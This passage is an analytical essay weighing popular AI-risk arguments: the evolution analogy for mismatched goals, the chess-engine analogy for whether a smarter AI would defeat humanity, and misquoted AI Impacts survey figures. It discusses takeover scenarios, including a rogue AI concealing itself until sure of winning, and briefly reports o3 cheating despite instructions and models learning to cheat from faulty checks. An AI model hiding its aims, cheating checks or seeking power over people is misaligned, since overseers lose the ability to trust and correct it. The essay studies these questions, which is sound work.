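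Yudkowsky and Soares see this as bad news. They think humans became honest and friendly partly because the genome was too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors had to seem like good friends before they were intelligent enough to work out when betrayal was safe, and the simplest way for evolution to achieve that was to make them good friends. A network can hold an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound like a friend without being one.

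*Human Values Are Contingent*, also in the supplement, gives a similar account of empathy. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a model, and this process was not well separated from their own feelings, so people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about humans as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this account as a guess and admit that the real story is probably more complicated.

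But the small genome also helps explain why humans don't care about their genes. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that early humans couldn't have learned that DNA existed from anything they saw or heard. Pain and hunger were easy to specify because people feel them directly, but to make humans care about DNA, selection would have had to build the concept into the brain through the genome, which would have been very difficult. A language model doesn't have this difficulty, because its training data includes millions of documents about human welfare and its developers can describe the goal they have in mind.

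The difference in information weakens both the hope that AI will become kind in the way humans did and the prediction that AI will ignore its training objective in the way humans ignore theirs. A writer who mentions only one of these effects gives a one-sided account.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares "caution against generic biological analogies", such as the idea that the language models of early 2023 were at the lizard or insect stage of evolution. They object that gradient descent is too different from natural selection, and recommend using even narrow analogies with care. The chapter's analogy is narrower, because it concerns only whether a process that selects for something produces a creature that wants it. But the same reason for caution applies to it, and readers of the short version won't have seen the warning.

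### Which part of biology corresponds to training?

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, thinks the analogy misdescribes how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he identifies three assumptions behind it. The first is that an outer process, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner program. The second is that the outer process does most of the design, so the engineers have little idea how the inner program works. The third is that the inner program is intelligent by itself, without the outer process continuing to run, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

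Byrnes expected at most two of the three to hold. When engineers wanted machines that flew like birds, they studied wings and aerodynamics and didn't simulate the evolution of flying animals. People also invented the well-known learning methods themselves. He thinks automatic search is best for programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. By contrast, he sees learning methods as taking a lot of compute to run and resting on fairly simple principles.

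He therefore prefers to compare evolution to the engineers, the human genome to the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a network, and an adult human to the trained network.

Part of this is now out of date. Byrnes wrote when GPT-3 was OpenAI's latest language model, and he doubted that a model of that type alone would be enough for AGI. Its successors are far more capable, and gradient descent still largely determines what goes on inside them. More importantly, anyone who quotes only his title to refute the book leaves out that he had no idea which picture would make safety easier, and expected "very difficult inner alignment problems in both cases".

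Quintin Pope also thinks that lifetime learning is the right comparison, but draws a more optimistic conclusion. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he objects to treating the savannah as the training environment and the modern world as the deployment environment. Modern people grew up near supermarkets rather than arriving there as fully trained hunter-gatherers, and their brains never stopped learning. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two separate training runs in different environments, and it's no surprise that they turned out differently.

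On this view, a child comes to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding. A reader of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* quotes Pope's answer to the corresponding worry about AI as "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Natural selection could not respond to ice cream within a few generations, but developers can change a reward in an afternoon.

A defender can reply that genes built the taste buds and set up a reward that tracked nutrition on the savannah but later stopped tracking it, so what people want still diverged from what selection favoured. That seems right, but it makes the example a failure of goal specification, because the reward no longer measures the right thing. That is closer to the paperclip story's lesson about wishing than to the lesson about training that Yudkowsky and Soares need the example to illustrate. The reader who quoted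 Pope had a more practical worry, that Pope's answer assumes the people building the AI want it to be aligned.

Pope mainly argues against another use of the same analogy. Some researchers argue that because human abilities grew suddenly after a long period of slow evolution, AI abilities could do the same, and safety methods would fail to keep up (the "sharp left turn" of his title). Pope explains the human case by comparing how fast brains and evolution learn. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than evolution could supply it.

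AI developers don't throw away a billion steps of learning for every one they keep, so Pope doesn't expect a similar jump in capability from ending such waste. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and other car makers have little to learn from its accidents. He still thinks AI systems that help with AI research could produce rapid progress, and that people should study that mechanism directly. The comparison with evolution may also fit better now that models reason at length between parameter updates, though this is still far from a lifetime of learning.

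### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

The analogy assumes that humans failed to want what evolution selected for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes this, starting with the word "gene", which can mean either a stretch of DNA or a unit of inheritance, whatever it is made of. Selection works on genes in the second sense. If it favoured copies of the molecule itself, animals would fill their cells with spare DNA, which would be very little burden to them. They don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their DNA.

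Few people care about DNA as a molecule, but many want children who take after them, and most want there to be future people broadly like themselves. According to the essay, wanting one's genes to continue means wanting these things. It adds that if our ancestors had been more obsessed with babies, they might have spent less time on the other things that led to industry and a population in the billions. A commenter found this last claim impossible to test. The commenter thought that humans, measured by their number of babies, are doing far better than chance but far worse than they could, and that whether this counts as aligned is a matter of interpretation.

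*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by the blogger Zack Davis between a pessimist named Doomimir and an optimist named Simplicia, makes a related point about how we describe training. A farmer who breeds cows for milk only determines which cows reproduce. One could therefore say that the cows are being bred for fitness and have failed because they don't care about it, but nobody describes cows this way. If we describe human evolution as the farmer describes breeding, by the traits selected, then selection trained humans to find food, mate, make allies and avoid disease, and most people still want to do all of these.

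Simplicia also thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. That may be true at this level of generality. An observer who understood taste buds could have guessed that people would one day enjoy something sweet and fatty, but probably not that they would want it frozen. Yudkowsky and Soares think the unpredictable details matter because a powerful AI might remake the world to suit those details, while optimists expect the general outline to matter more.

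Even so, humans are not fully aligned with reproduction. Someone who has no children and doesn't want any may be content, and may understand evolution better than most parents. The commenter on the essay would probably call an AI with a similar relationship to its training misaligned. But in the popular argument, humans stand for a machine that fills the universe with squiggles, and a species that loves its children and wants its descendants to flourish is not much like that machine.

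### What one example can prove

Defenders can answer most of these objections by claiming only that a process can select for a result without producing a creature that wants it. One example is enough to show this, however unusual, and humans who use contraception are one. The example works even though genomes aren't neural networks and nobody supervised evolution.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much, and even Simplicia calls the belief in question "a really dumb idea". Specialists may not need the correction, but plenty of other people do. They might naturally expect a company that trains its AI to be kind to get a kind AI, just as they might expect an obedience class to produce an obedient dog. The contraception example is a useful and brief correction for them.

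The analogy is weak evidence of how likely the mismatch is. Doomimir insists on evolution as our only example of one optimising process producing another that is generally intelligent. Even if that were still true, one example would be a weak basis for a forecast, especially when evolution and AI training differ in most of the ways that affect the result. If a bridge collapses because nobody inspected it, we learn that bridges can collapse, but little about how often inspected ones do.

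Better evidence is also available now. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares two uses of the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties. That fact is a sensible starting point for guessing about the next war, but a poor way to estimate casualties in a war already under way, because any direct count is better evidence. In 2005, a broad comparison with evolution might have been among the best evidence about how trained machines would behave, but researchers can now train the machines and watch. METR's finding that o3 kept cheating after clear instructions not to is better evidence about today's training methods than any fact about apes, though a defender of the analogy could fairly add that neither shows what a superintelligence would want.

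### Breeding instead of evolution

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) called natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for AI training, mainly because people can deliberately shape the training. He suggested animal breeding instead. He thought that if humans had been bred to be friendly and open to correction, they would quite likely be both, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding carefully, he thought it might not break down until their descendants were far more capable than anyone alive.

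Christiano rejects the evolution analogy as a guide to how hard the problem is, saying that breeding suggests "a different and much more tentative conclusion", but he still takes the problem very seriously. He begins the same list of agreements and disagreements by accepting that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that training a system on a reward doesn't in general make it want the reward, and that very capable systems with all sorts of motives might behave well in training to protect their influence.

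Breeding is slower and clumsier than gradient descent. Breeders have to wait for useful variations to appear, and can do little with traits the animal doesn't already have. As Simplicia remarks, nobody expects to breed an animal that speaks perfect English, though developers routinely train networks to do so. Natural selection acted only on whether our ancestors reproduced, which left a great deal open about what they would want. Developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which leaves much less open about what a network will want.

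Doomimir raises two awkward cases, though. When experimenters selected insects that lived in small groups, they got insects that ate one another's larvae rather than insects that had fewer young. When breeders selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got hens that bullied their neighbours into laying less. Simplicia blames the breeders for not thinking about what they were really selecting for. That's fair, but AI developers sometimes make the same mistake, as when faulty checks teach models to cheat.

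Defenders of the book's pessimism make a similar point with tigers. A tiger's bright orange coat stands out to people in a forest, but deer and many other prey animals can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for hiding from deer didn't favour green fur over orange. Developers may likewise be unable to see some of the ways a network differs from what they want, and selection can't correct differences that nobody measures. Dog breeders at least start with an animal whose general nature they know, yet when they bred for flat faces, they got pugs that struggle to breathe.

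How much this matters depends on which patterns training prefers among the many that fit the examples. Simplicia says that it strongly favours simple ones, which is the usual explanation for why networks can handle new cases. Hubinger and colleagues relied on the same preference for simplicity to argue that training might produce a wrong goal. Both can be right, since a preference for simplicity rules out arbitrary goals more easily than it rules out a simple goal that differs slightly from the intended one. Nobody has a theory that predicts which goal a particular training run will produce.

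Breeding also leaves out what Yudkowsky and Soares consider most dangerous. Dogs never become more intelligent than their breeders or get the chance to take over. An AI that has behaved well as an assistant might one day have options nobody could safely test it on. Similarly, telling someone they are emperor of the galaxy wouldn't show how they would behave if they really were. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden jump from low intelligence to high, and that developers can keep training and checking systems as they gradually improve. The two analogies differ mostly in whether they assume an abrupt, unsupervised change or steady supervision, so choosing between them means taking a position on how AI development will go.

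### Choosing an analogy

Matthew Barnett, who argued with MIRI about what GPT-4 had shown, complains that people choose analogies for AI to leave the impression they want. AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra passed on a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear off your face when it grows up. Barnett asks why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a carefully raised creature could turn on its owner, but showing that AI is likely to do so requires explaining why it is more like a chimpanzee than a retriever, and that explanation would make the analogy unnecessary.

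He makes the same distinction about evolution. The analogy can show that a system might end up with a goal other than the one its training rewarded, but anyone who uses it to predict what will happen should explain why they chose it over learning within a human lifetime. He would prefer people to argue about the details of AI systems and rely much less on analogies of any sort.

Writers have drawn both comfort and worry from evolution. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) discusses an article written with Simon Friederich and says that whether a superintelligent computer should terrify us depends crucially on whether it evolved by natural selection. Natural selection is brutally competitive and tends to produce selfish creatures, so Boudry sees the difference between evolution and AI training as possibly comforting. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, note that evolution happened to make humans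 kind, and worry that training won't repeat the accident.

People who defend analogies answer that there is no neutral way to talk about machines that don't exist yet. Barnett himself describes AI systems settling into society as helpers and friends, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Any explanation of why those trends should continue will involve a comparison with something, and an analogy at least makes that comparison explicit. The public will also give the subject only limited attention. If careful people refuse to use analogies, listeners will still hear careless ones, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world.

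*The Evolution Argument Sucks* is the most critical of analogies. When a friend asked for a better one, its author admitted to having none and thought the right response was to stop using them. If someone learning about rockets asks what motion in space is like, the honest answer is that it isn't like anything they know. An analogy that is accurate enough to explain a point but not to support it makes people feel they understand something they don't.

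This goes too far. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to introduce an unfamiliar idea, labelled it as an illustration, and then argued for the idea with buttons, lamps and planners. If you deleted every mention of biology from the paper, most of the reasoning would remain. That is a reasonable test for popular writing too. A talk passes if it uses contraceptives to explain what a mismatched goal is and then gives reasons from AI training to expect one. The four-line argument fails because evolution is its only support.

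A popular author with space for one more sentence could also add a more optimistic analogy, such as the domestication of dogs. Over thousands of years, people selected wolves for living alongside humans and got dogs. Most dogs like people, but a few bite them, and pugs can't breathe properly. If chapter 4 had begun with this example, readers would still have learned that selecting for a trait doesn't guarantee it and can have unwanted side effects. But they would have been much less inclined to believe that an AI won't want what its developers trained it to want, or that trying to shape its goals is hopeless.

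They would be more likely to ask whether the breeders are careful, what the breeders have forgotten to check, and what happens when the animal becomes smarter than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares's answers to those questions may be right, but they depend on how early faults in a trained system appear and whether people can repair them in time, which examples about apes or dogs can't establish.

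## The chess engine analogy: does the smarter player always win?

The evolution analogy is about the goals a trained machine would have. Popular authors often use chess to discuss who would win if those goals differed from people's. Carlsmith covers that question in his fifth premise, disempowerment, so a short version of his argument that treats the machine's victory as obvious skips one of the most disputed steps.

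Sceptics often ask how exactly a computer program would defeat eight billion people. The reply from the chess analogy is that a strong engine will beat you even though you can't say exactly how.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes an imagined game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess either player's next move by looking for the best one he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. He still expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end, and a draw or a loss would count against it.

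His everyday example is a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. If your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads, you can predict that you'll end up at the airport even though you can't predict a single turn.

One reader saw nothing strange in this, since if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. The reader added that we know Kasparov can beat ordinary masters because he has done it so often. Drivers and thermostats have good records too, but no machine has a record of defeating humanity. Yudkowsky claimed to know Kasparov's motivations only "within the confines of the chess board".

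In a popular version of the analogy, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. According to titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Miles saw no point in discussing the details of the fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". That is a good reply to anyone who demands the AGI's exact plan before taking the threat seriously. But whether it holds as a forecast depends on where the two sides start, which the comparison leaves out.

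### What chess ratings predict

Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. The gap between two ratings, meaning the opponent's rating minus the player's own, gives the player's expected score:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a small-town player, Mr. Humman, rates his chances against a visiting International Master at forty-sixty. A young woman points out that the visitor must be rated at least 2400, so Humman would need to be about 2330. Under the Elo formula, that 70-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.40. A gap of 400 gives 1 in 11, and every further 400 points makes the expected score roughly ten times smaller.

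The blogger titotal plays chess casually online and has an estimated rating of about 1100. Stockfish 14, a free chess engine, has an estimated rating of 3549. Under the Elo formula, that 2449-point gap gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million (10^(2449/400) ≈ 1.3 million).

Nobody has played enough games to check that figure. It extends a formula that works for closer matches, and titotal calls such estimates crude when the gap is very large. The real chance is probably even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. The young woman in the parable explains to Humman why ratings work. If one chess player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will usually beat the third, though this didn't have to be true.

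The analogy also survives a common objection, that today's AI makes mistakes no child would make. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search nears the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game. Yet Stockfish's rating is more than 800 points above the highest any human has reached, which shows that an opponent can have silly blind spots and still win nearly every game.

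### What the comparison leaves out

Both players in a chess game start with the same sixteen pieces. A machine in conflict with humanity would start with whatever its developers had given it, while people would have the power stations, the factories and the armies. The comparison with chess therefore makes the machine's starting position look stronger than it might be.

Other differences favour the machine. Chess players can see the whole board, but a machine could conceal what it was doing. The rules of chess also never change. In an article for *Fortune*, Kasparov (2017) pointed out that chess has strict rules and a clear goal, which suited the old kind of smart machine, and that business, education and investing are less tidy. Intelligence is a bigger advantage where there is more to discover. Any careful adult can draw at noughts and crosses against the best computer, because the game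 is too simple for greater intelligence to help. A machine that could invent new technology would have far more options than a chess player has.

A larger world doesn't always help the smarter side. In Yudkowsky's parable, the visiting master tells Humman that he surely knows many things the master doesn't, but not about chess. The master says one player can be "just better" in the "smaller universe of chess". Some tasks outside chess are also so chaotic that extra intelligence adds little. For example, nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year.

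Finally, both sides in a chess game have agreed to play. They know who the opponent is and when the game has begun, they take turns, and each plays alone. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory argues that people in a real conflict would not act alone, but would use every tool they had, including other AI systems.

### An amateur with an extra queen

Chess players of unequal strength can make a game competitive by having the stronger player start with pieces missing, which is called giving odds. As a child, titotal needed queen odds to have any chance against a father who was very good at chess. As an adult, titotal tried the same thing against Stockfish on the chess site Lichess, with the engine set to its highest level and given one second per move.

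titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish playing without its queen, by avoiding obvious blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), the human started with 39 points against 30, a 30 percent advantage. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the count was 27 against 18, a 50 percent advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

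Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half its games against titotal. Without a rook, it won about twenty in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about thirty more games to win one. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so in the opening titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, titotal lost every game.

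The Elo formula also works backwards, giving the rating that someone would need to score as well against Stockfish in normal games.

| Stockfish starts without | Material, human against engine | Human win rate | Rating needed for the same score in normal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 39 to 34 | About 2% | About 2870 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | About 50% | About 3550 |
| A queen | 39 to 30 | About 90% | About 3930 |

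An extra rook thus made an amateur about as effective against Stockfish as the best human player would be in a normal game. titotal's own figure for the rook is a little lower, about 2750. The samples are small, especially for the bishops, but the difference between one in 1.3 million and nine in ten is far too large to be due to luck.

titotal concluded from this that Miles's reasoning can't be right as stated, because it implies that Stockfish should have won without its queen, and it didn't. Some resource imbalances are too great for any amount of intelligence to overcome. So people might defeat a rogue AI if they discovered it early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. A less intelligent AI under human control might also beat a more intelligent rogue one if it had enough resources.

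We can't tell from the experiment what would count as an extra queen in the real world. titotal admits it would have to be far more than a 30 percent advantage in numbers, since generals have won battles while badly outnumbered. Secrets, betrayal and new technology also favour the more intelligent side. But humans' material advantage over an AI could be enormous, and titotal writes that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm at 800 km/h.

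Readers replied that the machine might be the one launching the missile, and that it would think far faster than people do. Speed matters less in chess, where the faster player still has to wait for the other to move, but outside chess a machine could act a thousand times while a committee arranged a meeting. Another reply was that an AI that has absorbed most of the world's written knowledge already has a huge resource of its own.

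The strongest objection to titotal's conclusion is to the words "if a rogue AI is caught early on". One reader argued that catching it is itself a battle of brains, and that no intelligent machine would reveal itself when it was weakest. It would behave well until it was sure of winning. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts on a head start, but a machine that is hiding must do roughly what people want, and they can use that time to test or replace it. It also has to become good at hiding before anybody notices it practising. The outcome then depends on how well people monitor their systems, which we can't learn from chess games.

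A chess player has to understand the game to benefit from extra material. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose it. People who expect a superintelligence to win from almost any position tend to think that humans are more like the eight-year-old than the club player, and that armies and power stations would help us about as little as the knight helps the child.

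### Engines that expect mistakes

Several readers noticed why Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent. It looks for the best move on the assumption that its opponent will also find the best moves, which works well in a normal game. But when it starts without its queen, nearly every move loses against perfect play, so it has little basis for choosing the move most likely to confuse an amateur.

Suppose an engine in that position can either play a quiet move or set a trap. The quiet move wins 5 percent of games against its human opponent. The trap wins the 30 percent of games in which a player of that strength misses the answer, but loses another piece in the rest. An engine that assumes perfect replies rates both options as lost and may prefer the quiet move because it loses more slowly. An engine with an accurate model of its opponent sets the trap because it wins more often.

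Volunteers have since built engines of the second kind from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine based on a neural network. The first, which starts without a knight, went online in November 2023 (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). It relied on a setting called contempt, which tunes the engine's play for a weaker opponent. But its network had learned from normal games, and it played worse the more pieces it started without. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes networks that seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and failed to account for the weaknesses their absence caused.

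The solution was to train networks for handicap games. Kaufman describes the process in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, as does Kolby Mcgowan, one of the programmers, in the same discussion. A network that starts with pieces missing plays at least 100,000 games, and for some handicaps more than 400,000, against another network that imitates human play. It learns which moves people tend to miss.

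The programmers also had to change how the engine searches ahead. An ordinary search finds better replies for the opponent the longer it runs, so the engine eventually rejects traps that might work against a human. The new method keeps the opponent's predicted replies fixed, so the search still accounts for the mistakes a real human would make. The engine also avoids exchanging pieces, which had been titotal's main tactic. Kaufman thinks this is good strategy against any opponent for the side with less material, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

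The results since then have been very different from titotal's.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Type of game | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | Long games | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Blitz | 14–20 |

Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, played the chess engine Leela with three minutes per side plus two seconds per move. When Leela started without a knight, he won the first game, then lost 13 of the next 15 and drew the others. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, calls this a good result by comparison, since players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 earlier games, with no wins. Nakamura expected a missing rook to make more of a difference and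 was surprised to lose that match too, with two wins, five draws and seven losses, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He had drawn an even faster match in which Leela had no queen.

Fast (blitz) games favour the engine. Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, complained in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that they prove nothing because it is "way too easy to make dumb errors". Kaufman agreed that the engine, Leela, would be rated several hundred points lower in long games. But he doubted that many titled players would play long games for a modest prize, and said that cheating would be harder to detect.

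The Jerusalem event, held on 29 November 2025, partly answers Whittington. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, with up to 12 games running on one machine. In the 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 22 points to the humans' 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. Every player who beat it had a move accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 92 percent.

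The field included two International Masters but no grandmasters, and many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings suggested. The organisers estimate that a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds in long games, and one rated about 2600 would do so at knight odds. They also estimate that Leela performs about 600 points better in blitz than in long games at rook odds, so more time to think helps the humans a great deal.

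In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed slightly more time. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong won the prize by 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day. He said that playing many very fast games against the version without a queen had helped, which suggests that people can also learn an opponent's habits.

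### How much of a head start is enough?

In 2023, titotal could fairly say that an extra queen was enough for an amateur to beat the best chess engine. By the end of 2024, Leela without its queen was playing at a Lichess rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the length of the games. titotal's Lichess rating for slower games is 1600. The Elo formula gives a 1600 player an expected score of 9 percent against even the bottom of Leela's range, whereas titotal had scored 90 percent against Stockfish.

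A later reviewer of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* calls its main result "severely undermined". Another could not tell whether Stockfish had done badly because the positions were unfamiliar or because it didn't exploit human weakness, since the new networks had dealt with both problems at once. The answer would matter outside chess. If unfamiliarity was the main cause, a machine might waste much of its intelligence in a situation that its training hadn't covered. But a machine that had learned from an enormous amount of human writing might not share Stockfish's weakness if the main cause was a poor model of its opponent.

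titotal's broader conclusion still holds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects games in which Leela starts without two or more pieces, and ordinary players do win when enough pieces are missing. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The data probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to move on to a harder handicap, and because many copy its fast pace and play worse than usual. In an account on Lichess, players describe losing to Leela from positions they thought they could win against Magnus Carlsen. Some of them eventually beat it by staying calm, keeping the position simple and exchanging pieces, much as titotal had.

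Some handicaps are too large for intelligence to overcome, but how large depends on the opponent, and people can badly misjudge this by testing the wrong one. The value of a queen didn't change between 2023 and 2024, but by then a few volunteers had trained an engine specifically to play without one. Anyone who wants to rely on humanity's head start should expect a margin that looks comfortable against today's systems to shrink, possibly suddenly.

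The chess analogy therefore supports the prediction that people should expect to lose a conflict with a machine if it is much better than they are at the things that decide the conflict and the two sides start roughly level. Being unable to foresee the machine's winning moves gives people no reason to expect otherwise. The analogy doesn't support Miles's stronger claim that details are pointless, because whether the machine starts without a knight or without nearly all its pieces is a detail that can decide the game.

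The organisers of these matches also had to forbid players from using chess engines, and Kaufman would not pay the prize to anyone he suspected of doing so. Leela's traps work only on opponents who fall for them, and a player with an extra rook and Stockfish running on a phone would rarely fall for one. Using an engine is cheating on Lichess, but getting help from other AI systems would be an obvious thing to do in a real conflict with a rogue AI, provided that those systems were really on people's side.

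## Evidence quoted without its conditions: a survey figure and a laboratory test

Writers with no room for an argument or an analogy often quote a number or tell an anecdote instead. A survey result depends on the question, and an experimental result depends on how the researchers set up the experiment, but short versions usually leave out both. The number or anecdote still seems more solid than reasoning, because somebody counted something or watched it happen.

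### "Half of AI researchers"

In a popular 2023 talk about the dangers of AI, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI". BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* reported the talk but left the 10 percent out of its headline, which said that half of researchers believed AI "Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct".

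The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group, invited about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. It put many questions to only a random subset of respondents so that the survey could cover more topics without getting longer. It asked one such subset how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent. Of the 162 people who answered, 81 gave 10 percent or more, according to Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*.

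So Harris was citing a real result, but he left out disempowerment. The question also covers futures in which everyone is alive and machines are permanently in charge, and nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 10 percent was for extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Sundin quotes from *Time*, left out both disempowerment and loss of control. Harris did better in a *New York Times* essay with Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin, quoted in Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023), which kept "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in brackets. But the essay left out loss of control, and it gave the number of people surveyed as about 700, when only 162 had answered this question.

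The missing words matter if the claim is that AI will kill everyone, but much less if it is about existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of power. In a 2022 study, forecasters estimated the chance of extinction alone, by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. These were different people from the survey's respondents, and their question had a deadline, so the missing words don't explain the whole gap between the study's figures and the survey's.

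### What happens under other wordings

AI Impacts also asked a broader question about "future AI advances" in general, without mentioning control. In 2022 the median answer from researchers was 5 percent, half the median for the question that mentioned control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) later adapted the broader question for a lay audience.

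*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the next survey, held in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. It repeated both questions and added a third, limited to the next 100 years. In both years it also asked nearly all respondents how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

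| Question | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% | 38% |

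The first two rows can't both be right as estimates. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be chance, since different people had answered the two questions, or that the more specific story might have seemed more believable because it matched how people imagine an AI disaster.

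The 2023 figures favour the second explanation. In 2022 the means differed by 4.8 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 2.7, so the gap could easily have been due to chance. In 2023 they differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, and chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The wording that Harris quoted probably draws higher answers.

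Sundin accused Harris and the others of choosing the question on which the risk came out twice as high. The median was twice as high on that question, but the medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 percent to 10. The share of researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more barely changes, from 47 percent on the broader question to 51 percent on the one about control. A careful speaker in 2023 could have used the broader question and said "nearly half".

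### Did only 4 percent answer?

Sundin's main objection, that 162 people out of 4,271 is a response rate of 4 percent, is a misunderstanding, because AI Impacts never showed the question to the other respondents. Its *FAQ* explains that random assignment makes the smaller group a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, and that in 2023 at least 95 percent of participants answered some version of each of the two kinds of question on extinction.

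A small random group makes the result less precise. Since 81 of the 162 respondents put the danger at 10 percent or more, the true share among people who took the survey could plausibly be from 42 to 58 percent. The risk of bias depends on the share of invited researchers who replied, which was 17 percent. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought there was no danger, only about 9 percent of the researchers invited would have put it at 10 percent or more.

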